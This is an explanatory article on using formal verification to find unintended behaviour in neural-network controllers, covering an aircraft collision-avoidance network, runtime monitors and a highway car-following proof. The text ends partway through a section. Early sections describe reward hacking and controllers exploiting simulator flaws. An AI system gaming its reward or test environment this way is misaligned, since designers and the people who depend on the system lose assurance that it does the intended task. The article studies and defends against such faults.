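# Detecting unintended behaviours in learned controllers with formal methods

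## How controllers are learned and what it means to verify one

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that chooses the actions of a system such as an aircraft, car or robot, and is trained instead of written by hand. Most of the training and testing takes place in simulation, and a controller that scores well there can still act dangerously in situations that the simulations rarely or never produced. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to find such situations or prove that none exist. Engineers have long used it on computer chips and ordinary software. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes how researchers have since applied it to robots controlled by neural networks.

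### The control loop and reinforcement learning

A controller repeatedly reads the state (the numbers that describe the system and its surroundings at that moment) and picks an action. The physical system responds, producing a new state for the controller to read. For a car that must follow another along a single lane, the state consists of the gap between the two cars and their speeds, and the actions are degrees of braking and accelerating. The response depends on mechanics and on what the car in front does next. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) analyse such a car in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* and assume only that its controller runs at least once every T seconds. Between runs, the last command stays in force.

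The rule that maps each state to an action is the controller's policy. In a neural network the rule is layers of arithmetic: each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, max(0, x). Nobody picks the weights by hand. In reinforcement learning an algorithm finds them by trial and error. The simulated car drives one episode after another, each a run with a start and an end, and after every action the simulator returns a number, the reward. The documentation of highway-env, a driving simulator, gives a typical formula:

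R = a · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b · collision

Here v is the car's speed, "collision" is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise, and the designer chooses the weights a and b. In the standard highway task of highway-env, an episode lasts 40 seconds, the policy makes one decision per second, and the speed term rises as v goes from 20 to 30 metres per second.

The algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the expected return, the average over episodes of the rewards added up:

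J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula penalises a crash by b but does not forbid it, and the penalty is averaged over episodes. If some arrangement of cars turns up once in 100,000 episodes, the policy's action there has almost no effect on J, so training does almost nothing to improve that action.

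### Where unintended behaviour comes from

An unintended behaviour is something a controller does that its designers neither asked for nor wanted. Cofer points out in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that engineers can trace such behaviour in conventional aircraft software to specific lines of code or to an element of a design model. A trained network has no such lines to inspect. Its unintended behaviour can come from the training data, and inputs absent from that data can trigger it. Four causes account for most of the unintended behaviours discussed below.

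A reward can leave out something the designers wanted. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that may learn to accelerate harshly because its reward counts progress but ignores passenger comfort. A reward can also include the right term but give it too little weight. Suppose that a and b in the formula above are both 1, that there is no discounting, and that a crash ends the episode. A car that drives at 30 metres per second for 20 seconds and then crashes collects 20 − 1 = 19, while a car that drives at 20 metres per second for the full 40 seconds without crashing collects 0. The best possible run is still fast and free of crashes, so the fault matters only where speed and safety conflict. Knox and colleagues found a similar fault in seven of the nine published rewards they examined, which scored a trip that ends in a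 crash halfway above staying parked. Behaviour that collects reward in a way nobody intended is usually called reward hacking. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, count it among the problems that led their laboratory to formal methods.

Training also barely covers some states. A car that has learned to keep its distance hardly ever ends up five metres behind a lorry at full speed, so its network gets almost no practice at responding to that situation. As the policy improves, the episodes contain fewer near-collisions, so the network gets even less practice in the states where a wrong action does the most harm. Learning algorithms do try actions that look inferior, which is called exploration, but this mainly reaches states close to the policy's usual path. Training therefore relies on the assumption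 that the states met in operation will come from the same distribution as those met in training. Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, regard that assumption as always false to some degree.

A controller can also learn unintended behaviour from flaws in its simulator. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) notes that most simulators let actions take effect instantly, whereas real machinery has delays. A policy that has learned to brake at the last moment in such a simulator will brake too late on a road. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn that a policy can score very well by "abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases", and they include wrong assumptions about how simulated people behave. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) mentions agents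 that learned to exploit the physics engine for an unexpected advantage. Simulation can still produce capable controllers, and Aljalbout and colleagues also report simulation-trained policies that beat human champions at drone racing. But behaviour that exploits a simulator's flaws is hard to detect within that simulator, because it looks like good driving there.

The last cause is that training roughly fixes the network's outputs at the states that came up, but doesn't directly constrain them at the states in between. A network that brakes correctly at gaps of 20 and 22 metres could in principle accelerate at 21. Designers assume that similar inputs give similar outputs and that the outputs change smoothly between them. Van Wesel and Goodloe describe both assumptions as often, though not always, true. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, distinguishes three places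 where they can fail: between training points, under small disturbances around a training point, and near the edge of the range of conditions the system was designed for.

Designers catch many faults by trial and error. All eight research teams that Knox and colleagues heard from had designed their rewards this way, training a controller, watching the result, adjusting the reward and training again. This may be why the same survey found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in published work on driving. But the method removes only faults that someone watching the simulation can see. Prebet and colleagues call the remaining unsafe behaviour "empirically invisible".

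### Two senses of "unknown unknown"

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing in February 2002. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), a white paper on the safety of learning systems, opens with his words. In a controller, an unknown unknown is an unintended behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, and the term covers two rather different things.

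An unknown unknown can be an unforeseen state in which a known requirement fails. For example, a following car must not hit the car ahead, but it might do so at one particular combination of gap and speeds that nobody suspected. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* uses the term in roughly this way, for scenarios in operation that were absent from development and testing, but narrows it to changes in a system's dynamics that leave the data looking normal.

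Unintended behaviour can also mean a kind of failure that nobody wrote a requirement against. Suppose the only requirement for the car is that it must not hit the car ahead. A policy that stops suddenly in an empty lane meets this requirement but endangers the driver behind.

Verification helps directly with unforeseen states but hardly at all with missing requirements. Somebody has to supply the property, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do, and the verifier then searches for states that violate it. Given the property "never hit the car ahead", a verifier can find a violating state that no engineer had imagined. It will not detect that the car stops dead in an empty lane until somebody adds a property that forbids this.

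Writing the property down is often the harder part of the work. Van Wesel and Goodloe go through the requirements for a learned automatic gearbox. "Does not shift down in first gear" is already precise, but "should not shift too quickly" is vague, so an engineer has to replace it with something like a ban on two shifts in immediate succession. That ban still allows the gearbox to shift, wait a moment and shift back, over and over. As van Wesel and Goodloe point out, making a vague requirement precise can leave other unwanted behaviour uncovered.

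For some learned systems, nobody knows how to write a property to verify. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird for a network that classifies pictures of birds. Without a specification, neither tests nor proofs can show that unintended behaviour is absent. Controllers are easier to specify because distances, speeds and turn rates are numbers, and engineers knew how to write rules about them long before neural networks existed. Local robustness, a property that requires little knowledge of the task, holds at a chosen input x₀ if every input within a distance δ of x₀ gives the same decision as x₀. Goodloe thinks researchers study it so much partly because so few other usable properties are known.

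### What a verifier establishes

Write the network as a function f, with a state x as its input and an action y = f(x) as its output. Let D be the set of states of interest and φ(x, y) the property. Formal verification tries to prove

for all x in D: φ(x, f(x)).

A test evaluates φ at one x or along one run, and between any two tested gaps, such as 20 and 21 metres, there are infinitely many others. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, gives this as the reason why simulation cannot guarantee that a network will act correctly in every situation. Dijkstra likewise said of software that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Passing more tests therefore cannot prove that φ holds for all states, and how much confidence it gives is a separate, statistical question.

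A proof covers infinitely many states by handling whole regions at once. If part of a network computes y = 2x − 1 and x lies between 1 and 3, then y lies between 1 and 5, and we know this without testing individual values. Neural network verifiers apply this kind of reasoning on a much larger scale.

If the claim is false, φ fails for at least one x in D, called a counterexample. A counterexample is a concrete state, so an engineer can feed it to the network and see the bad action without trusting the verifier. A proof requires more trust because it gives the engineer nothing as easy to check. Falsification, a weaker technique, only searches for counterexamples. Manganaris and colleagues observe that it is good at finding bugs but gives no guarantee when it finds none.

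The formula above covers only the network's inputs and outputs, with no physics, so checking it is an open-loop analysis. The gearbox rule against shifting down in first gear can be checked this way, because whether the controller breaks it depends only on the state and the action. Another rule, that the controller must not drive the engine above 6,000 revolutions per minute, depends on what the engine does after the shift. Checking it takes a closed-loop analysis, which covers the network and a mathematical model of the machine as each acts on the other over time. An open-loop counterexample may be a state that the real system never reaches, and an open-loop proof that the car always brakes at short range does not show that braking is enough. Closed-loop analysis answers the question people care about, but it is harder. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains that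 the network's output affects its next input, so any imprecision in the analysis of one step carries over into the next and grows.

Many closed-loop methods estimate the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get to from a given set of starting states. They usually compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If this larger set includes no collisions, then no run from those starting states leads to one. If it does include a collision, the result is inconclusive, because the system may not actually be able to reach that state. These calculations normally cover a fixed period, perhaps ten seconds of driving.

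A safety proof can cover unlimited time by using an invariant, which is a condition on states that, once true, stays true at every later step. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately crude model of a car, which has a position p on a line, sets its velocity v directly, and must keep p > 0. We can think of p as the gap to a parked car, which shrinks when v is negative. Suppose the controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds and may choose any v for which p + T·v > 0. If the gap is 10 metres and T is one second, the car may close the gap at any speed below 10 metres per second. After t seconds, where t is at most T, the position is p + t·v. This lies between p and p + T·v, which are both positive, so p stays positive until the next decision, when the same argument applies again. Therefore p > 0 holds however long the trip lasts.

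The rule "any v for which p + T·v > 0" is an example of a control envelope, which specifies the actions proved safe in each state and allows any of them to be chosen. Engineers can apply the rule while the car is driving, using a runtime monitor that checks every action and replaces any that breaks it. They can also use a verifier beforehand to check whether the network's own choice of v satisfies p + T·v > 0 for every p > 0. This approach is attractive because the check is open-loop and concerns a single decision, but if it succeeds, the invariant guarantees that the closed loop is safe for unlimited time.

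A more realistic car needs an invariant stronger than the property. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, takes 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a parked car, it has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. The invariant must therefore also require enough room to stop. Somebody has to find a condition strong enough that it stays true once it holds, but loose enough to permit ordinary driving.

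Verifiers also differ in soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never calls an unsafe system safe, and a complete one always reaches a correct verdict on its stated problem. Methods that overestimate the reachable set are sound but usually incomplete, because they can end in "unsure". An exact answer is possible for a ReLU network in isolation, since the network is made of finitely many linear pieces, but the problem is NP-complete, so in practice the computing time can explode as the network grows. Everett's 2021 tutorial describes exact solving as often prohibitively slow for networks of reasonable size, and most of the methods it covers accept some "unsure" answers to run faster.

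A soundness guarantee covers only the stated problem, which for a closed loop includes the model of the physics. In the full car model of Prebet and colleagues, the road is a single straight lane, reaction time never exceeds T, cars never reverse, and braking always meets a stated minimum. If worn brakes fall below that minimum, the proof no longer covers the car.

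## An aircraft collision-avoidance network that had been flight tested

In 2021 Boeing flew a learned controller near Moses Lake, Washington. The controller planned a route to take a Cessna 208 Caravan safely past a second light aircraft on a conflicting course. In *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (2023), Liu, Cofer and Osipychev analysed the controller's neural network with a verifier. They found states at the edge of the required separation in which the network steers closer to the other aircraft when it could have avoided doing so. They also examined six kinds of encounter, such as two aircraft meeting head-on, and in five of them the network could give commands they considered wrong.

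The work was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. Osipychev had helped to train the controller at Boeing, and Cofer led the Collins team, so the analysts knew the system well. Anyone can repeat the analysis using the network and scripts they published.

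### The task and the training

The controller has to keep the Caravan at least 2,000 metres horizontally from the other aircraft (the intruder) and return it to its original route once that is safe. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe training controllers for this task in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*. Their simulated airspace is a square 20 kilometres wide with no altitude, and aircraft in it turn at up to 3 degrees per second. The intruder flies straight and never reacts, and the controller knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly. To make conflicts frequent, the team started both aircraft on a circle and pointed them at its centre. Training took 100 million one-second steps, or about three years of simulated flying.

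The reward was 100 for returning to the route without coming too close to the intruder, −10 for keeping the distance but missing the route, and −100 for coming too close. Suppose the Caravan can either stay away and miss its route, or try to return with a probability p of coming too close. Trying to return has an expected reward of 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p, which is higher than −10 whenever p is below 0.55, so maximising the reward can mean accepting a large risk of coming too close. As with the driving reward discussed earlier, this matters only when the Caravan cannot both keep its distance and return to its route, and in most encounters it can do both.

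In more than 10,000 simulated encounters with random starting conditions, the trained controller avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most of the failures began with the two aircraft so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues still thought the failure rate was too high to use the controller without a separate safety layer.

Those figures come from a version with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a required separation of 1,000 metres. The project produced several policies, and Liu and colleagues chose a smaller one that changes only the direction of flight, at a fixed speed. It has two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each and a required separation of 2,000 metres. They write that this network had flown in the test with two aircraft. The 98% therefore indicates how such networks perform in simulation, but the figure for the analysed network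 may differ.

The network reads eight numbers:

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | distance to the intruder |
| d_v | distance to the line from the starting point to the goal |
| d_i | distance to the starting point |
| v_r | relative speed, v_i / v_o − 1, where v_i is the intruder's speed and v_o the Caravan's |
| β_i | direction of the intruder, measured from the Caravan's heading |
| ψ_r | the intruder's heading minus the Caravan's heading |
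| β_g | direction of the goal, measured from the Caravan's heading |
| β_v | direction of the line from start to goal, measured from the Caravan's heading |

Its single output passes through the function tanh, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying the result by 3 gives the turn rate ω in degrees per second. Positive values turn the Caravan right and negative values turn it left.

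### How Marabou answers a query

Marabou, the verifier that Liu and colleagues used, checks a property of a network by searching for numbers that satisfy a list of constraints. The constraints describe the network's arithmetic, the set of inputs to consider and the violation to look for. Any numbers that satisfy them all are a counterexample. If Marabou shows that no such numbers exist, the property holds for every input in the set.

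A toy network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the method:

y = max(0, x) − 12 · max(0, x − 0.9), for x between 0 and 1

The property is that the output y must never be negative. y rises in step with x up to 0.9, then drops steeply to −0.2 at x = 1. It is negative when x is above 10.8/11 (about 0.982), so the property fails on only 1.8% of the inputs. The probability that fifty random tests all miss those inputs is (1 − 0.018)^50, or about 40%.

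Marabou would look for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y negative. A ReLU is hard to handle because it isn't linear, but it consists of two linear pieces. If its input is positive, it is active and passes the input on unchanged. If its input is negative, it is inactive and outputs 0. The first ReLU in the toy network receives x itself, which is never negative here, so Marabou can treat it as always active. The second receives x − 0.9, which can have either sign, so Marabou splits the problem into two cases:

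- **Inactive:** x is at most 0.9 and the second ReLU outputs 0. Then y = x, which cannot be negative.
- **Active:** x is at least 0.9 and the second ReLU outputs x − 0.9. Then y = x − 12(x − 0.9) = 10.8 − 11x, which is negative for x above 0.982.

Each case contains only linear constraints, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, either finds a solution or proves that none exists. In the active case it might return x = 1, where y = −0.2. The interval from 0.9 to 1 is a counterexample region because it contains a counterexample and the network is a single linear function throughout it. If the property had been that y never falls below −0.25, neither case would have had a solution, which would have proved the property for all x between 0 and 1.

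The Boeing network has 128 ReLUs, so checking every combination could mean 2^128 cases, a number with 39 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to avoid most of this work. Its algorithm lets the simplex search break the ReLU rule temporarily and repairs the violations as it goes. On the toy network, it might start at x = 0 and make y negative by giving the second ReLU a positive output, even though that ReLU's input is −0.9. To repair this, it raises x, which pushes y up again, and it keeps adjusting until all the constraints hold. It splits a ReLU into cases only after trying to repair it five times.

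Reluplex also repeatedly narrows the range of values that each ReLU's input can take. Once that range lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU needs no split, as with the first one in the toy network. Katz and colleagues tried the algorithm on networks of 300 ReLUs that issue collision-avoidance advice, and often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the algorithm to convolutional networks, a type often used on images.

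Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tool still works by case analysis but now searches differently within each case. It adds up how far the current values violate the ReLU constraints, tries to reduce the total to zero, and splits on the ReLU that affects the total most.

Both programs round numbers in their calculations, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex is therefore not strictly guaranteed to be sound. Marabou can now support some of its proofs with certificates that a separate program checks, and it produced them for 113 of 180 standard test problems. Rounding matters less for Liu and colleagues' main findings, which are counterexamples that anyone can check by running the network.

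### Turning separation into a linear question

The Caravan must stay at least 2,000 metres from the intruder throughout the flight, so checking this requirement directly would take a closed-loop analysis. Liu and colleagues point out that no algorithm can settle such questions for all neural network controllers of systems with nonlinear physics. Because the Caravan cannot get too close without crossing the 2,000-metre boundary, they instead checked whether the network's next turn at exactly that distance would bring the two aircraft closer together.

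To see how fast the distance changes, draw a straight line from the Caravan to the intruder. The Caravan moves along it towards the intruder at speed v_o cos φ, where φ is the angle between the line and the Caravan's heading after its turn. The intruder moves along it away from the Caravan at v_i cos α, where α is the angle between the line and the intruder's heading. The distance therefore changes at the rate

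d′ = v_i cos α − v_o cos φ

and the aircraft are getting closer when d′ is negative. In terms of the network's inputs and output, α = β_i − ψ_r and φ = β_i − ωΔt, where Δt is the one second between decisions.

The cosines are a problem because Marabou's queries had to be linear. But if both aircraft fly at the same speed, d′ is negative exactly when cos α is less than cos φ. For angles between 0 and 180 degrees the cosine falls as the angle grows, so this is the same as α > φ. Substituting the two expressions gives

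β_i − ψ_r > β_i − ωΔt

and β_i cancels, which leaves ωΔt > ψ_r. With the intruder on the right, the gap shrinks if the Caravan turns further right than the intruder is already pointing.

For example, suppose both aircraft fly at 60 metres per second, with the intruder directly to the right (β_i = 90 degrees) and pointing 1 degree further right than the Caravan (ψ_r = 1). If neither turned, they would slowly drift apart. If the network turns the Caravan 2 degrees to the right, then α = 89 and φ = 88 degrees, and d′ = 60 × (0.0175 − 0.0349), so the gap shrinks by about 1 metre per second.

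The Caravan can turn at most 3 degrees in a second. Whatever the network does, the distance between the aircraft shrinks if the intruder's heading points towards the Caravan's path by more than that, and grows if it points away by more than that. Liu and colleagues therefore considered only relative headings between −3 and 3 degrees, where the network's choice affects whether the distance shrinks or grows. The limited turn rate also means that keeping 2,000 metres away cannot serve as an invariant by itself, because the Caravan, like the car that needs room to stop, has to start turning before it gets that close.

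The version of Marabou that Liu and colleagues used could not handle tanh (Marabou 2.0 can), so they removed it from the network and converted the turn rates in their queries to match. For example, a turn of more than 2 degrees per second means that tanh returned more than 2/3, which happens exactly when its input is above about 0.80. The converted queries are equivalent to the originals because tanh is always increasing. The distance to the route line depends on the sine of β_g, which Marabou's linear format also could not express, so each query fixed β_g at a single value. A counterexample found this way is still valid, but a proof would cover only the chosen values of β_g.

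### Violations, flipped turns and unexpected manoeuvres

Liu and colleagues ran the separation check for a series of intruder angles between 0 and 180 degrees, which cover the Caravan's right-hand side. At each of these angles, Marabou found a state in which the distance falls below 2,000 metres although a different turn would have prevented it.

Liu and colleagues also tested local robustness at five input points. For each, they let all eight inputs vary by up to δ and used Marabou to check whether the turn could change direction. At one point, a δ of 0.02 was enough to change a strong left turn into a right turn. The network's angle inputs are scaled so that 180 degrees equals 1, so 0.02 is 3.6 degrees. They warn that the aircraft might swing back and forth between left and right turns.

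A controller that passes some intruders on the left and others on the right has to switch somewhere, so a change of direction between two similar inputs isn't always a fault. Because the network's output varies continuously, it must also command no turn for some inputs in between. How much this matters depends on where the switch occurs. If it occurs when the intruder is dead ahead and close, a small measurement error could keep the Caravan from turning consistently either way when it most needs to turn.

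The last set of queries covered six encounters in which the analysts had a clear idea of what the Caravan should do. In all six it starts out on its planned course:

| Encounter | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Head-on | turn to avoid a collision |
| Intruder approaches from behind | turn to avoid a collision |
| Side by side, same direction, close together | do not fly towards the intruder |
| Side by side, opposite directions, close together | do not fly towards the intruder |
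| Intruder approaches from the right, close | turn left |
| Intruder far away | stay on course, with no strong turns |

The network met the expectation in only one of the six. As an example of a result that matched expectations, Cofer said in a 2023 talk that the Caravan always turns away when the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. The separation violations can still occur because the Caravan may not turn far enough. If the intruder's heading converges with the Caravan's by 2 degrees and the Caravan turns away by only 1, the aircraft still get closer.

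These results show that bad commands exist, but not how common they are. An encounter counts as failed if it has a single counterexample, just as the toy network fails its property even though only 1.8% of its inputs violate it. Some encounters also matter more than others. An unnecessary turn when the intruder is far away wastes time and fuel, but it is much less dangerous than flying straight on towards an aircraft ahead.

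### Why simulation missed these states

Liu and colleagues think the network was trained too little on the states where it fails. Their separation check covers aircraft exactly 2,000 metres apart with headings within 3 degrees of each other, and they think the training simulations probably did not reach such states often.

The way Osipychev and colleagues started their episodes supports this. Two aircraft that start on a circle and point at its centre have similar headings only if they start close together. On a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, aircraft whose headings differ by 3 degrees start about 520 metres apart, and aircraft that start 2,000 metres apart have headings that differ by more than 11 degrees. No episode could therefore begin in the states that the separation check examines. The aircraft could reach those states only in the middle of a manoeuvre, and would rarely do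 so under a policy that had learned to turn early. Running more tests that start the same way would not remove this gap in coverage.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Liu and colleagues did not report how often training visited the failing states, or whether more training there would have fixed the fault. The reward may also have contributed, since it makes returning to the route worth a considerable risk. Retraining would help distinguish these causes. Liu and colleagues suggest starting new training episodes from the counterexamples, or using them as worked examples, since an engineer usually knows which turn would have been correct.

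Earlier work with Reluplex, covered in a later section, examined networks that learned from a complete table of correct manoeuvres. The Boeing network had no such table, so nobody could compare its answers with correct ones across the whole range of inputs. The usual measure of thoroughness for aircraft software, how much of the code the tests run, would not have revealed the gap either, because even a few tests run practically all of a network's code.

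### What the counterexamples mean for a real flight

Like other open-loop checks, the separation check does not show that an aircraft would ever reach the states the check found. A controller that turns the aircraft early enough may never bring it within 2,000 metres of an intruder with almost the same heading. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose combining their check with a reachability analysis, which could produce a complete flight from a starting state to the violation.

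The loss of separation can also be tiny. In the states considered, the relative heading is within 3 degrees and the turn is at most 3 degrees, so even at 70 metres per second the gap shrinks by little more than 7 metres in the next second. An aircraft 1,993 metres from another has broken the rule but is in no immediate danger of collision.

The danger depends on what the network does next. In the example above, the Caravan turns 2 degrees right and begins to approach the intruder at about 1 metre per second. If it turns back a second later, it has come about a metre closer. If it keeps turning right by 2 degrees every second, then after ten seconds it is approaching at about 19 metres per second and has come roughly 100 metres closer. The separation check treats both cases the same because it looks at only one decision. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free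 Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, lists the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main difficulties in verifying collision avoidance by neural networks.

The head-on encounter is more worrying, because two aircraft each flying at 60 metres per second would close a 2,000-metre gap in under 17 seconds. The analysis doesn't show how long the network would keep giving the wrong command there either. But the Caravan needs time to turn, so several wrong commands could leave it too little time to avoid a collision.

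### The monitor and the backup planner

In the flight test, the aircraft's existing controller followed a route generated with the network and corrected for differences between the simplified simulator and the real aircraft. Osipychev and colleagues had found that connecting the network's output directly to the aircraft's controls was unreliable and caused oscillations. Their software therefore ran the network repeatedly in the simulator and recorded the path as 20 waypoints spaced 20 seconds apart, which took less than 60 milliseconds to compute.

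This design allowed the whole plan to be examined before the aircraft flew it. The Collins team added a runtime monitor and a backup planner that did not use the network. Cofer's diagram of the system shows that an alert about an intruder prompted both planners to propose a route. The monitor predicted the intruder's path and the Caravan's path under each plan, assessed whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart, and selected the plan to fly. If the network's route came too close to the intruder, the monitor could choose the backup route.

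The team tested this arrangement with various encounter geometries, with a moving storm cell as an additional obstacle, and with a deliberately defective network. The defective network gave the monitor bad plans to reject, which a well-trained one might not have done. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an earlier project in which the Collins team used the same approach. In that project, a network estimated an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. The team trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

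A monitor of this kind can prevent a loss of separation even if nobody knows which states make the network fail, which is a considerable advantage over trying to find and repair every counterexample. Its protection still depends on the intruder flying roughly as predicted and on the backup planner finding a safe route. Cofer also asked whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. In this case they probably can, because predicting two paths and measuring the distance between them takes little more than geometry.

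The monitor detects only violations of the requirement it checks. A route that swings left and right would pass if it always stayed more than 2,000 metres from the intruder, so detecting the instability that the robustness test suggested would require a separate check.

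## A highway driving network that crashed when the car ahead braked hard

The Boeing analysis examined one turn at a time, so it could not show whether a bad turn would end in a collision. Prebet and colleagues addressed this for a simpler system, a car following another along a single lane. They combined a check of single decisions with a proof about the cars' motion, so that a network passing the check would never hit the car ahead, however long the trip. Both networks they checked failed. One had completed 1,000 simulated runs without a crash, but it crashed in 996 out of 1,000 runs when the car ahead braked hard and the car it controlled had weaker brakes.

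The problem came from a highway driving case study set by ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. Participants received a written specification, some trained networks and a configuration of highway-env, the driving simulator described earlier.

### From a proof about the car to a question about the network

The method starts with a control envelope and a proof that every controller obeying it is safe. Prebet and colleagues wrote theirs in differential dynamic logic, a language for programs that mix decisions with physical motion. For the crude car introduced earlier, which chooses its velocity v and must keep its position p above 0, the safety statement is

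T > 0 and p > 0 → [ ( v := \*; ?(p + T·v > 0); move at velocity v for at most T seconds )\* ] p > 0

Here v := \* picks any velocity, and the question mark discards choices that break the condition after it. The star at the end repeats the loop any number of times, and the square brackets mean that p > 0 must hold after every possible run. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each step of the proof. People still have to guide it, because no algorithm can settle every statement of this kind, as Fulton and Platzer explain in *Safe AI for CPS*.

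This proof covers every controller that obeys p + T·v > 0, but it does not establish whether a particular network obeys it. To check that, Prebet and colleagues first used ModelPlex, an algorithm that turns an envelope into a formula about the values before and after a decision. If v⁺ is the newly chosen velocity, the formula for the crude car is p + T·v⁺ > 0, together with the conditions that the controller leaves the position unchanged and resets its clock. Checking a decision against this formula takes only arithmetic.

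They then searched for any state inside the invariant in which the network breaks the formula. This step is called VerSAILLE, and it comes from Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. For the crude car, this is the open-loop check described earlier: for every p,

p > 0 → p + T·v⁺ > 0

where v⁺ is the network's output for p. With T = 1, a network that computes v⁺ = −p/2 passes, because p − p/2 is positive whenever p is. One that computes v⁺ = −p/2 − 1 fails for every p up to 2.

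Teuber and colleagues proved that the envelope's safety proof also applies to any network that passes this check. The method needs both kinds of tool because KeYmaera X can prove properties of motion over unlimited time but is not built to work through the arithmetic of a large network, while a network verifier handles that arithmetic but does not model physics. The check ignores states outside the invariant, where a crash may be unavoidable whatever the controller does. Every counterexample is therefore a state in which the network selected a forbidden action although a safe one existed.

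### How much room the car needs

The full model has two cars that accelerate and brake. The car ahead may do either at any moment, up to fixed limits, whereas it drove at constant speed in the cruise-control example that Teuber and colleagues had used a year earlier. The following car makes a decision at least every T seconds. Its brakes slow it by at least b_min, while the car ahead can brake as hard as b_max.

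A proof about this model must allow for an emergency stop at any moment, even if real drivers seldom make one. Fulton and Platzer argue that a safety analysis must account for a disturbance even if its probability is only 5%, since it may still happen at some point on a long drive.

Suppose the following car idles, meaning that it neither brakes nor accelerates until its next decision. In the worst case the car ahead starts an emergency stop at once. The follower then travels for T seconds at its current speed v_e before it can brake, and it must still come to rest behind the other car. If x_e and x_o are the positions of the follower and the car ahead, v_o is the speed of the car ahead and L is the length of a car, idling is safe only if

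x_e + v_e·T + v_e² / (2·b_min) + L < x_o + v_o² / (2·b_max)

For illustration, let both cars drive at 30 metres per second, with T = 1 second and L = 5 metres. Let b_min be 3 and b_max 5 metres per second squared. The follower covers 30 metres before braking and 150 metres while braking, and the car ahead needs 90 metres to stop. The positions must therefore differ by more than 30 + 150 + 5 − 90 = 95 metres. The same reasoning gives a threshold for each action:

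| Action for the next second | Positions must differ by more than |
|---|---|
| Brake | 65 m |
| Idle | 95 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | about 152 m |

At these speeds, the invariant holds only if the cars are at least 65 metres apart, which is the distance needed for braking. If they are closer, even braking immediately may not prevent a collision.

Suppose the two cars are 80 metres apart and the network idles. If the car ahead brakes as hard as it can and the follower brakes a second later at 3 metres per second squared, the follower hits the stationary car at about 9.5 metres per second. If the follower had braked immediately, it would have stopped with 15 metres to spare. This state would be a counterexample.

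KeYmaera X checked the proof for the following car in about 15 seconds and roughly 21,000 steps. Prebet and colleagues also had to connect the proof to the networks, which output scores for braking, idling and accelerating rather than an acceleration. The surrounding software carries out the action with the highest score. The verifier therefore had to check whether any state in the invariant gives idling or accelerating the highest score when the corresponding distance is too short.

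The condition contains squared speeds, so verifiers limited to linear constraints cannot check it directly. The Boeing analysts had to fix one input at chosen values because of the same limit. Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, a tool built by Teuber and colleagues, which approximates the nonlinear conditions with linear ones and passes the resulting queries to an ordinary network verifier. When the verifier finds a possible violation, NCubeV checks the exact condition across the whole surrounding region on which the network is a single linear function. It can also list every counterexample region instead of stopping at one.

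### A network with a perfect record

Prebet and colleagues could not apply their proof to the networks supplied with the case study because the simulator implemented the actions differently from the specification. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car, but in the supplied configuration each action raised or lowered a target speed in steps of 5 metres per second, and a separate controller brought the car towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowered the target to 15 and the car sped up. Similarly, "faster" could slow the car down.

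They therefore switched to a setting in which the actions set the acceleration directly, and trained a new network. This setting is also easy to misconfigure. It takes a minimum and a maximum acceleration, and if a user enters a list of accelerations instead, the simulator interpolates between the first two. The new network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs and never crashed in Prebet and colleagues' 1,000 runs of the default simulator.

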